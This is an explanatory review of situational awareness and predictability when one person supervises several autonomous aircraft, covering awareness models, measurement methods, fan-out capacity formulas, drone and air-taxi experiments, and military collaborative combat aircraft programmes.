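# Situational awareness and predictability when one person supervises several autonomous aircraft

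## Supervising several aircraft and what awareness means

One person can now supervise several aircraft at the same time. The aircraft fly themselves, and some also plan part of their own flight, while the supervisor sets goals, watches, and steps in when something goes wrong. Engineers write this arrangement as m:N, where m people supervise a larger number N of vehicles. Delivery companies already work this way, air-taxi developers plan to, and the US Air Force is buying combat drones that will take orders from a fighter pilot. In each case, it is unclear whether the supervisor keeps a usable picture of what each aircraft is doing, and whether an aircraft that chooses its own actions is harder to anticipate than one that follows a fixed plan.

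Suppose one person is supervising four air taxis over a city, and one taxi reports a motor running hot. The supervisor opens that aircraft's status page, reads the temperatures, speaks to a maintenance engineer and sends the aircraft to a nearby landing pad. These steps take about two minutes. Halfway through, another taxi turns left to avoid a storm cell. Its software chose the new route without being told to, based on the weather and the charge left in the battery. The new route passes close to the pad where the faulty aircraft is about to land. The other two taxis carry on as planned.

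The supervisor's job is supervisory control. Chancey and Politowicz (2024), in *NASA Study*, a set of slides on interruptions in multi-vehicle work, use the engineer Thomas Sheridan's definition, in which the human sets subgoals now and then and gets information back from a computer, while the computer runs the inner loop of moving the controls, sensing the result and correcting. For example, if the human's subgoal is "Land at that pad", the computer handles everything from the order to the touchdown. Chancey and Politowicz compare the job to that of the airline pilot who is not flying, who follows the present and projected flight path, calls out deviations and intervenes if necessary. The comparison slightly overstates the similarity, since the airline pilot monitors only one aircraft, from inside it, sitting next to the colleague who has the controls.

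The supervisor needs situational awareness. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, gives the standard account, a model with three levels. At Level 1, perception, the supervisor notices that the taxi near the storm has changed heading. At Level 2, comprehension, the supervisor understands that the taxi is detouring round the weather, that the detour uses battery, and that it matters because another aircraft is landing nearby. At Level 3, projection, the supervisor foresees that the two aircraft will reach the same patch of sky in ninety seconds. The levels need not occur in that order, since a supervisor who remembers the forecast may expect the turn before it shows on the screen.

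Endsley named attention and working memory as the critical limits on awareness, and dealing with the hot motor uses up both. People get around those limits with a mental model, a working understanding of how a system behaves, which lets them explain its present state and predict the next one. Someone who has watched these taxis respond to fifty storms can predict what they will do in the next one without keeping track of every heading.

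A person's mental model can also be wrong without their knowing it. Nguyen, Lim and colleagues (2018), in *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments*, describe how pilots lose awareness. A pilot misses a critical event, so the model begins to differ from reality, and the pilot then interprets later events to fit it. Eventually something happens that doesn't fit the model, and the pilot has to rebuild it in a hurry, if there is time. The same could happen to the supervisor of the four taxis. The supervisor would at first take a proximity alert at the landing pad for a sensor error, because they believe the other taxi is still across the river.

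Autonomy is an aircraft's ability to choose its own actions towards a goal, including changing its plan without being told. Chancey and Politowicz quote a fairly strict definition from the US National Research Council in 2014, which requires an autonomous system to work out a new course of action where no predefined plan exists and to have the authority to carry it out. The taxi in the example meets this definition, but a taxi that switches to a stored bad-weather route does not. The software in the example has the authority to turn, but the human is still responsible for the flight.

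Predictability is how well a particular person can forecast what the aircraft will do next from the information they have. An engineer watching the route planner's weather feed could have predicted the left turn a minute ahead, but the supervisor, who was reading motor temperatures, could not. Whether an aircraft is predictable therefore depends on who is supervising it and what their display shows. Even fully deterministic software can surprise everyone in the control room. Predictability also directly affects level 3 awareness, because projecting what an autonomous aircraft will do means forecasting its choices as well as its motion.

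### Measuring awareness

Nguyen and colleagues sort the methods of measuring awareness into six families. The argument about supervisors relies mostly on three of them: freeze-probe tests, questions during the task, and self-ratings.

In a freeze-probe test, the experimenter stops a simulation at a random moment, blanks the displays, asks questions, and scores the answers against the true state of the simulation at that moment. The best-known version is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Chancey and Politowicz designed a freeze-probe test in which drone operators and pilots watch recordings of two or four air taxis while an unrelated memory task repeatedly interrupts them. Three times per recording, and never in the first three minutes, the experimenters stop it and spend 75 seconds on questions such as where all the aircraft are, how high and how fast they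 are flying, whether they are turning or climbing, and which sector each will enter next. Participants also rate their confidence in each answer, so the researchers can distinguish someone who is unsure from someone who is confident but wrong. By October 2024, eight of a planned thirty people had taken part.

The method's great strength is that answers can be marked right or wrong. Nguyen and colleagues report that its critics suspect it tests memory. A supervisor who has forgotten an altitude but knows where to find it on the screen would score as unaware, yet might do fine at work. The freeze also interrupts the job. Endsley addressed this early on in *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, which reported two studies where the interruptions did not intrude on normal behaviour, but Nguyen and colleagues still list intrusion as a drawback. However well the method is validated,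 it also cannot be used to freeze real aircraft in flight.

Asking questions during the task avoids that problem. In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), an expert questions the operator while the work continues and records the answers and response times. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* makes the same distinction for remote driving, with SAGAT suited to simulators and likely to be difficult to use in real traffic, and SPAM designed for use during the activity. The weakness of SPAM is that a question can direct the operator to the answer. A supervisor who is asked whether any taxi has left its filed route will look, find the detour, and answer correctly, even if they didn't know about it before the question.

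Self-ratings are the easiest option. After the session, people score their own awareness on a scale, most often the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). This needs no simulator and doesn't interrupt the task, so it suits flight tests. But people cannot report what they do not know they missed. Nguyen and colleagues add that people who performed well tend to rate their awareness as good, and that they forget the periods when it was poor. If both taxis land safely, the supervisor in the example will probably remember handling the motor fault well and forget any lapses in awareness.

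*Measuring Situation Awareness*, a January 2026 review of earlier reviews, found that self-ratings of awareness diverged strongly from probe scores. A few studies showed moderate correlations between SART self-ratings and the probes, but most showed no significant correlation. The review took all of this evidence from a single earlier analysis, so it counts as one body of work rather than several independent ones. The explanation offered there is that people rate their confidence and workload when asked to rate their awareness.

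*The effects of a dual task on gaze behavior*, a flight-simulator experiment, shows how that could happen. Pilots with few flying hours rated themselves on SART after plain flying and again after flying with a second task, and their average score fell from 21.5 to 18.0. A SART score is rated understanding plus the rated supply of attention, minus the rated demand on it. Demand rose from 6.3 to 10.7 and supply from 17.7 to 19.3. Together those changes account for about four fifths of the fall, so most of the drop in "awareness" came from pilots reporting that they were busier. Rated understanding, the part closest to what Endsley means by awareness, did not change significantly.

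People are often less aware when they are busier. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024), people operated unmanned vehicles on an inspection task, and their awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose. An awareness rating that follows workload may therefore change in the right direction on average, but it will still miss the supervisor who feels calm because they have not noticed anything.

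The clearest example of people being confident despite gaps in their awareness comes from nursing. *Real-time assessment of triage nurse situational awareness (SA)* used SAGAT to score 40 nurses on four components. Twenty were very or extremely confident, but only four of the 40 got all four components right, so at least sixteen of the confident nurses had missed something. Most of the 40 scored two or three, which the study counts as acceptable. Triage also differs from aviation, but nothing about a control room suggests that supervisors would be better at recognizing what they had missed.

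The remaining methods (ratings by an observer, eye tracking, and performance itself) are less direct. A person can look at a symbol without taking it in. Performance is an appealing measure because employers care about it, and it does seem to be related to awareness. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association. Claims about the size of the link need some care. *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) criticised an earlier synthesis by Endsley for selecting results by their statistical significance, which inflates the estimate. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that the link can fail in individual cases, since an expert can perform well with poor awareness and a novice can see everything and still perform badly.

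### Present practice

Parcel delivery has the highest ratios of aircraft to operators. Chancey and Politowicz cite a 2021 paper for a figure of 24 aircraft to one operator at Zipline, a drone-delivery company. They also mention early multi-aircraft operations by Zipline in Ghana and by its competitor Wing in Australia. The ratio is lower for air taxis. Wisk, which is developing an air taxi with no pilot on board, has proposed three per supervisor. Laboratory estimates of how many vehicles one person can handle range from two drones to twelve missiles, and the answer given in the slides is "it depends".

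Military practice differs in that the supervisor is also flying. Under the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, uncrewed jets will work with crewed fighters under a pilot's direction. Two designs are in production, the FQ-42 Vengeance from General Atomics and the FQ-44 Fury from Anduril. The Air Force wants at least 500 aircraft by 2032.

In October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed one of these aircraft in flight for the first time, a YFQ-44A, the test version of the Fury. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the pilot gave high-level directives, which software on board interpreted and carried out in real time. ExecutiveGov likewise reported that the aircraft received broad tactical instructions and worked out how to follow them through manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. This was supervisory control in Sheridan's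 sense, with one person supervising one aircraft. The Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres, the tasks or the autonomy software, according to *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026), so outsiders cannot tell how much the aircraft decided or how well the pilot could anticipate it. An F-22 pilot had already directed an older drone, an MQ-20, from a cockpit tablet a year earlier, according to FlightGlobal's *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight*.

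In November 2026, several CCAs flew in formation under autonomy software, Shield AI's Hivemind, for the first time, as Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*. The flight showed that the aircraft can fly together, but whether one busy pilot can keep track of them is a separate question.

The proposed number of CCAs per pilot has varied. An early planning assumption was two for each fighter, and TWZ's *200 NGAD Fighters, 1,000 Advanced Drones In USAF’s Future Plans* quotes Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, calling the underlying figures "somewhat arbitrary". In September 2024 he spoke of starting with a range of three to five, according to TWZ's *F-35 AI-Enabled Drone Controller Capability Successfully Demonstrated*. In January 2025 Major General Joseph Kunkel, the service's director of force design,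 said that the workable ratio was "bigger than we thought" and that fairly simple algorithms had cut pilot workload enough to allow it. Lockheed Martin's chief executive claimed the same day that an F-35 could already control eight. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’* reports both statements, as well as Kunkel's remark that the exact number was classified.

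The mood at the end of 2026 was less optimistic. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, noted that people had proposed ratios from 3:1 to 8:1 and that the number the Air Force now expects is "not entirely clear". The headline comes from Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, who said that cognitive load was already overwhelming operators in real time. Both he and Kunkel gave professional judgements without publishing measurements to support them.

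Aerospace America's *Air Force pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from concept to combat readiness* describes a mock engagement at Eglin Air Force Base in which an F-15E and an F-16 flew with two autonomous XQ-58 drones, mainly to understand the pilot's workload and situational awareness. Pilots' preferences are a weaker guide to their awareness. Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force’s Robot Wingmen* reports that pilots first demanded as much information and control as they could get, then asked for less as repetition made them confident. We can't tell from this whether they had built good mental models and no longer needed the data, or were like the confident nurses.

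### The points in dispute

People who study these systems and people who build them agree on most of the definitions above. They part on four questions.

- Does the supervisor have to follow each aircraft, or is it enough to know the state of the fleet and hear about exceptions?
- Does handing more decisions to the aircraft weaken the supervisor's ability to step in when one of those decisions is bad?
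- If the display shows what an aircraft plans to do and why, can the supervisor predict it again?
- Should designers prevent surprising behaviour as such, or judge it case by case, given that the unexpected left turn may have been the safest thing the taxi could do?

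## The case that awareness fails as aircraft are added

The argument for limiting the number of aircraft starts from the claim that a supervisor can work through only one difficult problem at a time. Meanwhile, the supervisor has to rely on memory for the state of every other aircraft, and that memory becomes more out of date the longer the problem lasts. Each added aircraft gives the supervisor more to remember and may cause more of the problems that keep the supervisor from checking on the others. People who hold this view accept that better displays help. They think the limit is lower than a simple count of tasks would suggest, and that a supervisor can exceed it without noticing.

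### What happens during a two-minute visit

While the supervisor of the four air taxis spent two minutes on a hot motor, the other three taxis got no attention. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (unmanned aerial vehicles, an older term for drones), describe people as serial processors, who can switch quickly between tasks but can solve only one complex problem at a time.

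Meanwhile, the supervisor's memory of those three taxis fades. Chancey and Politowicz base this step on a theory Altmann and Trafton published in 2002, in which the memory of a paused task decays while attention is elsewhere. The longer the interruption, the more Level 1 details, such as altitudes and headings, a person is expected to forget. A good mental model may make up for some of the loss, but only if the supervisor knows what the aircraft is reacting to. The taxi that turned left was avoiding a storm cell, which the supervisor had not looked at since the motor alarm.

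The supervisor may also miss the turn itself. Psychologists call the failure to notice a change "change blindness". A moving symbol tends to catch the eye, but only if the person is looking at it when it moves. In laboratories, a blink or a briefly blank screen can hide a change. Chancey and Politowicz cite research in which pilots failed to notice the indicator light for their flight mode. When the taxi supervisor looks up from the status page, the map shows four aircraft in plausible places. To see that one of them is off its route, the supervisor has to compare the map with a memory that has been fading for two minutes.

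Regaining situational awareness after an interruption takes time. Wan, Scott and Cummings (2007) explain in *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Mission Control Operations* that the delay depends on how long people need to recall where they were and what they have to do next. They also cite a 1995 study in which supervisors failed to return to their earlier activity after almost half of their interruptions. That figure comes from research on workplaces in general, and an alarm would probably bring an air-taxi supervisor back more reliably.

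If another taxi needs a decision during this time, it has to wait, and each delay adds to the next. The longer the supervisor spends on one aircraft, the more of the others change in the meantime, and the longer it takes to catch up on the next one.

### The fan-out formula

Researchers working on ground robots produced a formula for how many vehicles one person can handle. An aircraft can look after itself for some time after a visit before its performance drops below an acceptable level. This is its neglect time, NT. The time the supervisor then needs to put it right is the interaction time, IT. One cycle for one aircraft lasts NT + IT, and the supervisor can fit (NT + IT) / IT visits into that cycle, each to a different aircraft. The result is the fan-out:

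fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

The "+ 1" is the aircraft that the supervisor is visiting.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each taxi can fly for 120 seconds without help and then needs 20 seconds of the supervisor's time. The fan-out, or the number of taxis one person can supervise, is 120 / 20 + 1 = 7. But helping seven taxis for 20 seconds each fills the whole 140-second cycle. This works only if the supervisor never pauses, no two taxis need help at once, and the supervisor always knows immediately which one to turn to.

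Cummings and Mitchell relaxed those assumptions by adding the time that aircraft spend waiting. They describe three kinds of wait:

- Interaction wait (WTI): the supervisor is already dealing with the aircraft and is working out what to do.
- Queue wait (WTQ): the supervisor is still busy with another aircraft.
- Lost-awareness wait (WTSA): the supervisor has not realised that the aircraft needs anything.

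Working out what to do was always part of interaction time, so the interaction wait stays inside IT. (The paper prints this term as IT(WTI), which looks like a multiplication but isn't one.) The revised formula adds up all the queue waits and all the lost-awareness waits and puts the total under the line:

fan-out = NT / (IT + total WTQ + total WTSA) + 1

If each taxi in the illustration waits 40 seconds, say 10 in a queue and 30 unnoticed, the fan-out is 120 / (20 + 40) + 1, or 3. The aircraft are as capable as before, and the supervisor takes no longer on each visit.

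By the same arithmetic, improving the aircraft may help less than people expect. Doubling the neglect time to 240 seconds raises the limit from 7 taxis to 13 under the original formula, but only from 3 to 5 with 40 seconds of waits. However, highly autonomous aircraft might hardly need visits at all, in which case models built on regular visits don't describe them.

The new denominator counts some time twice. A taxi queues because the supervisor is visiting another one, so the same seconds count as both a visit and a wait, which lowers the estimate. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as a more conservative upper limit and say that it does not predict exactly how many vehicles a person could control. Waits also get longer as the fleet grows, so a wait measured with four aircraft is probably too short for a fleet of ten and too long for a fleet of two.

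### Waiting times with four simulated drones

Cummings and Mitchell then measured the waits. Twelve people each supervised four simulated combat drones on a mission against enemy air defences. Most were military officers or officer trainees and nine had flown aircraft, but none had operated drones on real missions. After at least 90 minutes of training, they did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that called for a change of plan and one with thirteen. The drones flew their own routes, while the participants replanned when threats or targets changed and answered questions from a simulated commander.

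Lost-awareness waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 for interaction waits and 35 for queue waits. Lost awareness accounted for 63% of all waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. A manager who sees a queue can hire someone to shorten it, but nobody in the control room can respond to a lost-awareness wait until someone notices the aircraft.

When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the busier session into the formula, the estimated capacity fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on which decision aid people had. An original estimate of ten aircraft, for example, would fall to between three and six.

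The 36% cut was for the group with the most automation, whose software armed and fired the weapons by itself unless they vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Although the software took over much of the routine work, drones still waited because people had not noticed the need for a new plan or route. A different aid highlighted periods when several drones would need attention together and suggested ways to spread the work out. The people who had it became fixated on fixing the future schedule while drones were already waiting, and Cummings and Mitchell concluded that they were not effectively controlling their four drones.

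The study had only twelve participants, three for each of the four aids it compared. Cummings and Mitchell caution that the low number limits how far the results generalise. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time, so the waits in seconds can't be assumed to match those in a real control room.

A less obvious weakness is how the study measured lost awareness. It counted the time when a drone needed attention and the participant was doing nothing, rather than using a freeze-probe test. Someone who was thinking, or had decided a problem could wait, would count as unaware. If someone was busy with one drone and didn't know a second was in trouble, the second drone's wait would count as queueing, provided they went straight to it afterwards. But the typical cases look like real lapses. People forgot to fire and left a drone circling over its target, or let one fly into a threat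 area without trying to redirect it.

### Busy time and larger fleets

The highest laboratory estimate, twelve vehicles, comes from a 2007 experiment by Cummings and Guerlain on the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) explain in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* that the missiles flew and navigated on their own, so operators handled only the mission. The missiles also needed no landing pad, so twelve is an estimate for very favourable conditions.

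Cummings and Guerlain also found that performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than about 70% of the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite two further studies for the same threshold. In the invented taxi example, 70% of the 140-second cycle is 98 seconds, enough for four 20-second visits but not quite five. A supervisor who stayed under the threshold could therefore handle four taxis instead of seven, even without counting any waiting time.

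Queueing theory gives one reason why trouble might start well before the supervisor is 100% busy. In the standard textbook model, problems arrive at random and take varying times to fix. The average wait before the supervisor starts on a problem is ρ / (1 − ρ) times the average time to fix one, where ρ is the share of time the supervisor is busy. At 50% busy, the average wait equals the average fix time. At 70% it is a little over twice as long as the fix time, and at 90% it is nine times as long. The model exaggerates the wait for small fleets, since a fleet of four can't produce a queue that long, but even there the wait grows faster than the workload.

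Busy time is a coarse guide to safety. Cummings and Mitchell point out that it lumps together different kinds of interaction. It is also misleading in the case they found most harmful, because a supervisor who sits idle while a taxi drifts off course unnoticed has a low busy time and appears to have spare capacity.

Other experiments with military drones put the number well below twelve. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues report an estimate of five combat drones per operator for a mission against air defences. People in that research performed well with any of the decision aids when the workload was low, and worse when it was high, so the estimate applies to one type of mission at a particular pace. Dunlap and colleagues tested four, six and eight combat drones in increasingly complex environments and chose four for their final design.

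*A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, by Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, reports a larger experiment in which 64 people directed simulated search vehicles through a building that would blow up after eight minutes. Each person did the task with two, four, six and eight vehicles. The vehicles planned their own paths, and the person chose or approved their destinations and helped them pick up objects. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of vehicles still inside at the end.

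Participants collected more objects as the team grew from two vehicles to four and from four to six, but going from six to eight made no significant difference. The number of vehicles they left behind also rose significantly from two vehicles to four and from four to six, then levelled off. Some participants had aids that suggested answers or let idle vehicles choose their own destinations. Those with both aids collected significantly more objects than those with neither, but the aids had no significant effect on how many vehicles were left behind.

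This fits the view that extra vehicles exceed what a person can attend to, and it suggests that automation can raise output without preventing lapses. Two features of the design weaken the second point. A team of eight has more vehicles to lose than a team of two, so the number lost could rise even if each vehicle were just as safe. And because a lost vehicle counted the same as one uncollected object, a participant could sensibly risk a vehicle to collect an object, which no air-taxi operator would do.

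Crandall and colleagues also built a more detailed model than fan-out. From their recordings, they worked out how a vehicle's state changed when the person attended to it and when they neglected it, how long people took to choose the next vehicle, and which one they chose. Five thousand simulated missions based on these patterns reproduced the number of objects collected almost exactly, but slightly overestimated the losses in larger teams. The original fan-out formula leaves out the time people took to choose the next vehicle, which included the time they needed to reorient themselves.

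That time is hard to isolate. Cummings and Mitchell could tell from mouse movements when a participant started working on a drone, but not when the participant understood what was going on. Their formula counts the effort of switching as part of interaction time, and they say the share of the total delay due to switching is unknown.

### Experiments with interruptions

Researchers test the claims about memory by interrupting people on purpose. *Effect of task interruption on the situation awareness of air traffic controllers* describes two such experiments with recent graduates entering air traffic control. In the first, with 44 participants, interruptions lowered situational awareness. In the second, with 80, awareness fell further when the interruption used the same sense as the main task, such as a visual interruption to a visual task. The taxi supervisor's map and page of motor temperatures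 are both visual, so switching from one to the other might reduce awareness more than hearing a spoken report from a colleague would.

In *Situation Awareness Recovery* (2014), Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues used a task closer to the supervisor's job. Students watched one, two or three videos, and the researchers interrupted half of the students. According to Chancey and Politowicz, the interrupted students scored significantly lower on understanding (Level 2) but not on perception (Level 1).

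That result fits poorly with the simplest version of the memory argument, in which the details fade first. One possible explanation is that people can reread an altitude on the screen in a second but need longer to work out what several changes mean together. If so, the interrupted supervisor could say where every taxi was and still not realise that two were heading for the same pad. However, a non-significant result doesn't show that perception was unharmed. Chancey and Politowicz also cite the study to support their prediction that adding vehicles will lower scores at both levels.

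Other experiments on multi-vehicle supervision are less clear. Chancey and Politowicz list a 2004 study in which experts who focused more on a chat window performed worse, although they answered awareness questions no less accurately. They also describe an experiment that found change blindness but no significant effect on the accuracy of people's awareness. So there is fair evidence that interrupted people miss changes, but weaker evidence that interruptions lower measured awareness of a fleet. Small samples may partly explain the weaker evidence. Chancey and Politowicz calculated that they would need about 25 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15% difference in awareness.

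Wan and colleagues describe research from 1997 in which interruptions improved performance on simple tasks, apparently because they made people concentrate harder, but harmed it on complex ones. An occasional question might therefore help someone watching a quiet fleet. The supervisor with the hot motor has a complex task, and the case for a limit depends on situations like that.

Wan and colleagues also tried to make recovery easier by giving the mission commander of a team of drone operators a timeline of important events, such as an attack on a convoy. People made more accurate decisions with it, especially in complex situations, but took longer to recover, and the benefit tended to be greater for participants without military experience. In a later study by Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings, interruption assistance made people both faster and more accurate, according to the University of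 Waterloo's *Interruption Recovery Aids for Mission Control Operations*. Designers can evidently make interruptions less disruptive, but a supervisor still has to stop and read the timeline.

The most relevant test is DRACO, Chancey and Politowicz's own study, in which people watch recordings of air taxis and are sometimes interrupted by a memory task. The task shows a series of positions on a screen, and participants judge whether each one matches the position three steps earlier. This occupies the kind of memory that people would use to keep track of aircraft on a map. The interruptions are short or long and frequent or rare, and some recordings have none. Every participant experiences every condition, so differences between people should not distort the comparison.

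Chancey and Politowicz predicted that longer interruptions would reduce perception and understanding, though less for people with accurate mental models, and that more frequent interruptions would reduce awareness at all three levels. They also expected people to do worse with four aircraft than with two. A clear result would help show whether interruptions or the number of aircraft reduces awareness. The team planned to start submitting papers in March 2025, but no results appear to have been published.

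A more specific number comes second-hand from tests at NASA's Langley Research Center. Aerospace America quotes Virginia Stouffer, a consultant who attended a conference presentation of the tests, as saying that the researchers "indicated firmly that more than four aircraft would be problematic". Politowicz told the magazine that the results might not apply to every case. A limit of four would be close to Wisk's proposal for air taxis and far below Zipline's ratio for parcels.

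### Sharing the load, and the pilot who cannot

Langley's own flight plans allow for one serious problem taking all of a supervisor's attention. At a July 2025 meeting of the m:N Working Group (2025), which brings together government, industry and academic specialists, Politowicz described a procedure in which operators hand over an "unhealthy" aircraft so that one person can concentrate on it. In the taxi example, a colleague would take the aircraft with the hot motor, and the supervisor would go back to watching the other three. This still allows a high ratio of aircraft to supervisors on ordinary days, but someone must be available to take over an aircraft that develops a serious problem.

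A handover also takes attention. A Predator, an armed US Air Force drone, crashed in Afghanistan in October 2009, just after one crew had handed it to another. Air Combat Command's *Officials release MQ-1B Predator accident report* attributes the crash to "channelized attention" by both crews' pilots, meaning that they focused so tightly on one thing that they lost awareness of the wider situation. The accident shows that two crews can lose track of one aircraft during a handover, though it is not direct evidence of how many aircraft a person can supervise.

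F-22 pilots are due to be the first to direct Collaborative Combat Aircraft from the air, and each flies alone, with no one else on board to take over a troublesome drone. Lieutenant General Cropsey explained his doubts about pilots' workload at a training and simulation conference on 1 December 2026. Trevithick reports that Cropsey expects the system to collect data from a huge range of sensors, make some sense of it and pass the result to the person responsible for lethal decisions. Cropsey argued that the design isn't finished until those decisions are largely intuitive in combat. He compared the goal to a phone, which is extremely complex inside but simple to use.

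This was a senior official's opinion, not a measurement. His remark that operators are already overwhelmed was about the military generally. His warning about CCA pilots was about a future in which the Air Force has connected everything, and it applied only "if we're not careful".

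## The case that dependable autonomy makes numbers matter less

A pilot who supervises Wing's delivery drones makes very few decisions about any one of them. Software assigns the orders, and the drones take off, deliver and return on their own. The pilot can stop more drones from leaving by pausing the system or, very rarely, order drones to land immediately. Most of the job is watching for crewed aircraft and bad weather. Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) argue in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, a joint study by Oregon State University and Wing, that the number of drones is therefore unlikely to limit such a pilot. They expect other things, such as the size and geography of the area, to matter more. Julie Adams, who led the study, said in Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* that delivery drones make business sense at scale, but that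 this will require making one person responsible for many of them.

Some of a supervisor's work is the same for any number of aircraft. One look at the weather report covers thirty drones or three hundred, and one pause command holds back all the drones still on the ground. But a bigger fleet has more faults in individual aircraft, and how much that increase matters depends on how dependable the aircraft are.

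Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each fault takes the supervisor two minutes to deal with. If each drone has one fault per 10 hours of flight, 30 drones take up 6 minutes of the supervisor's hour and 76 drones take up 15. If each drone has one fault per 1,000 hours, 76 drones take up about 9 seconds of the hour on average. The work still grows in proportion to the fleet, but there is so little that the growth hardly matters. In the fan-out formula, such a long neglect time means there is almost no limit on the number of drones one person can supervise.

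For this to work, faults have to be rare, and the supervisor has to notice the exceptions. The Oregon State and Wing study tested the second condition but not the first, since none of its planned events was a drone fault.

### Six pilots and 76 drones

Seven Wing pilots took part, but the researchers dropped one because the simulator had the wrong settings. The other six had been in the job for one month to four and a half years. Each worked two simulated 60-minute shifts on the same day, using Wing's delivery display to cover a 37-by-20-mile area around Dallas–Fort Worth.

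In the first shift, three pilots supervised drones from 10 nests (the bases where the drones take off and land) and three supervised drones from 24. Both groups had about 30 drones in the air. In the second shift, all six pilots had 24 nests and an average of about 76 drones in the air, with a peak of 96.

Each shift had six ten-minute blocks. The first, third and fifth were routine. In the second, a crewed aircraft appeared on the traffic display, and the pilot had to judge whether it would come close enough to justify pausing deliveries. In the fourth, two crewed aircraft appeared. The researchers designed these encounters so that the pilot should keep watching but not pause. In the last block, the weather turned bad, and the pilot was supposed to pause deliveries for the rest of the shift.

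The pilots wore a chest strap, eye-tracking glasses, a microphone and armbands. An algorithm developed at Oregon State turned the readings into a workload score from 0 to 100, where 20 to 59 is normal and 60 or more is overload. The pilots also rated their own workload twice in each block and answered three questions about the situation while they worked.

| | 10 nests, first shift | 24 nests, first shift | 24 nests, second shift |
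|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Average drones in flight | 27.33 | 30.67 | 76.33 |
| Workload from sensors | 28.51 | 29.39 | 29.21 |
| Pilots' own workload ratings (rescaled to 100) | 23.98 | 20.80 | 18.43 |
| Correct answers | 92.59% | 92.59% | 96.30% |

Adams and colleagues found no significant difference in overall workload between the conditions, and the scores never came near overload. The few exceptions were tiny. Late in the block with two crewed aircraft, more drones and more nests each raised workload by a statistically reliable amount. The number of nests also affected workload late in the weather block.

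Eye tracking showed that 71% of the time pilots spent looking at the four displays went to the traffic display and 24% to the Wing display, which shows the drones. The recorded times work out to about 11 minutes per pilot on the Wing display in the first shift and under 10 minutes in the second, when more drones were in the air. Divided by the average number of drones in flight, that is about 24 seconds per drone over the whole hour in the first shift and 8 seconds in the second. Eight seconds isn't necessarily too little, because one glance at a map can take in many drones, but it suggests that these pilots were mainly supervising the airspace, as they should if the argument is right.

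Their average number of interactions with the displays and reference materials, such as clicking on an aircraft or checking the manual, also fell from 263 in the first shift to 206 in the second.

### The workload formula

Before looking at the results, it helps to know what the researchers' own model predicted. They used IMPRINT Pro, a program for modelling how much work a job involves. As supplied, it adds the same amount of workload for every extra aircraft. Adams and colleagues thought this was wrong for Wing's drones and replaced it with a logarithmic formula:

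w = a(1 + r ln n)

In this formula, w is the workload of monitoring n aircraft, a is the workload of monitoring one, r sets how quickly workload rises, and ln is the natural logarithm. With one aircraft, ln n is zero, so the workload is a. Each doubling of the fleet adds the same amount of work, so going from 40 drones to 80 adds no more than going from one to two.

The reasoning is that people scan a display efficiently, so search time grows more slowly than the number of items on it. The formula assumes that workload rises in proportion to search time. Adams and colleagues set r at 0.5, drawing on Adams's earlier work with robot swarms and a project for the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than estimating it from the six pilots' data.

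With r = 0.5, the predicted workload for 30 drones is a × (1 + 0.5 × 3.40), or 2.70a. For 76 drones it is a × (1 + 0.5 × 4.33), or 3.17a. Going from 30 to 76 drones therefore raises the predicted workload by about 17%. If workload grew in proportion to the number of drones, it would rise by about 150%.

The full model added the work of handling crewed aircraft, bad weather and the researchers' questions. It predicted an average workload of 77.80 for the first shift and 91.83 for the second, which would mean overload in both, but the sensor scores were around 29. The gap was widest in the block with two crewed aircraft and the larger number of drones, where the model predicted 119 and the sensor score was 27.

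Adams and colleagues attribute the gap to the limits of the modelling tool and the lack of accurate workload models for this kind of job. That is plausible, but it means the experiment doesn't confirm the logarithmic formula, which predicted a modest rise where the sensors showed almost none. Either the formula still overstates the effect of fleet size, or the sensor score isn't sensitive enough to pick up a modest rise. The score rose slightly when one crewed aircraft appeared, so it can detect some extra work. But when two appeared, it was no higher than in the routine blocks, which is harder to explain.

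### Does this debunk the older theory?

Adams and colleagues say their results "debunk" the traditional theory that adding aircraft harms a pilot's performance. They say the theory was developed in the early 2010s for ground robots, not highly autonomous aircraft. This is partly fair, since fan-out did come from ground robots. But Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, published in 2008, used simulated drones that flew their own routes.

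The two experiments may not conflict, because Cummings and Mitchell's participants had to replan for individual drones and Wing's pilots did not. What counts may be how much work each aircraft leaves for the supervisor. If so, the Wing study shows that the number of aircraft matters little in a job like Wing's, but it is much weaker evidence about air taxis or combat drones that need individual decisions.

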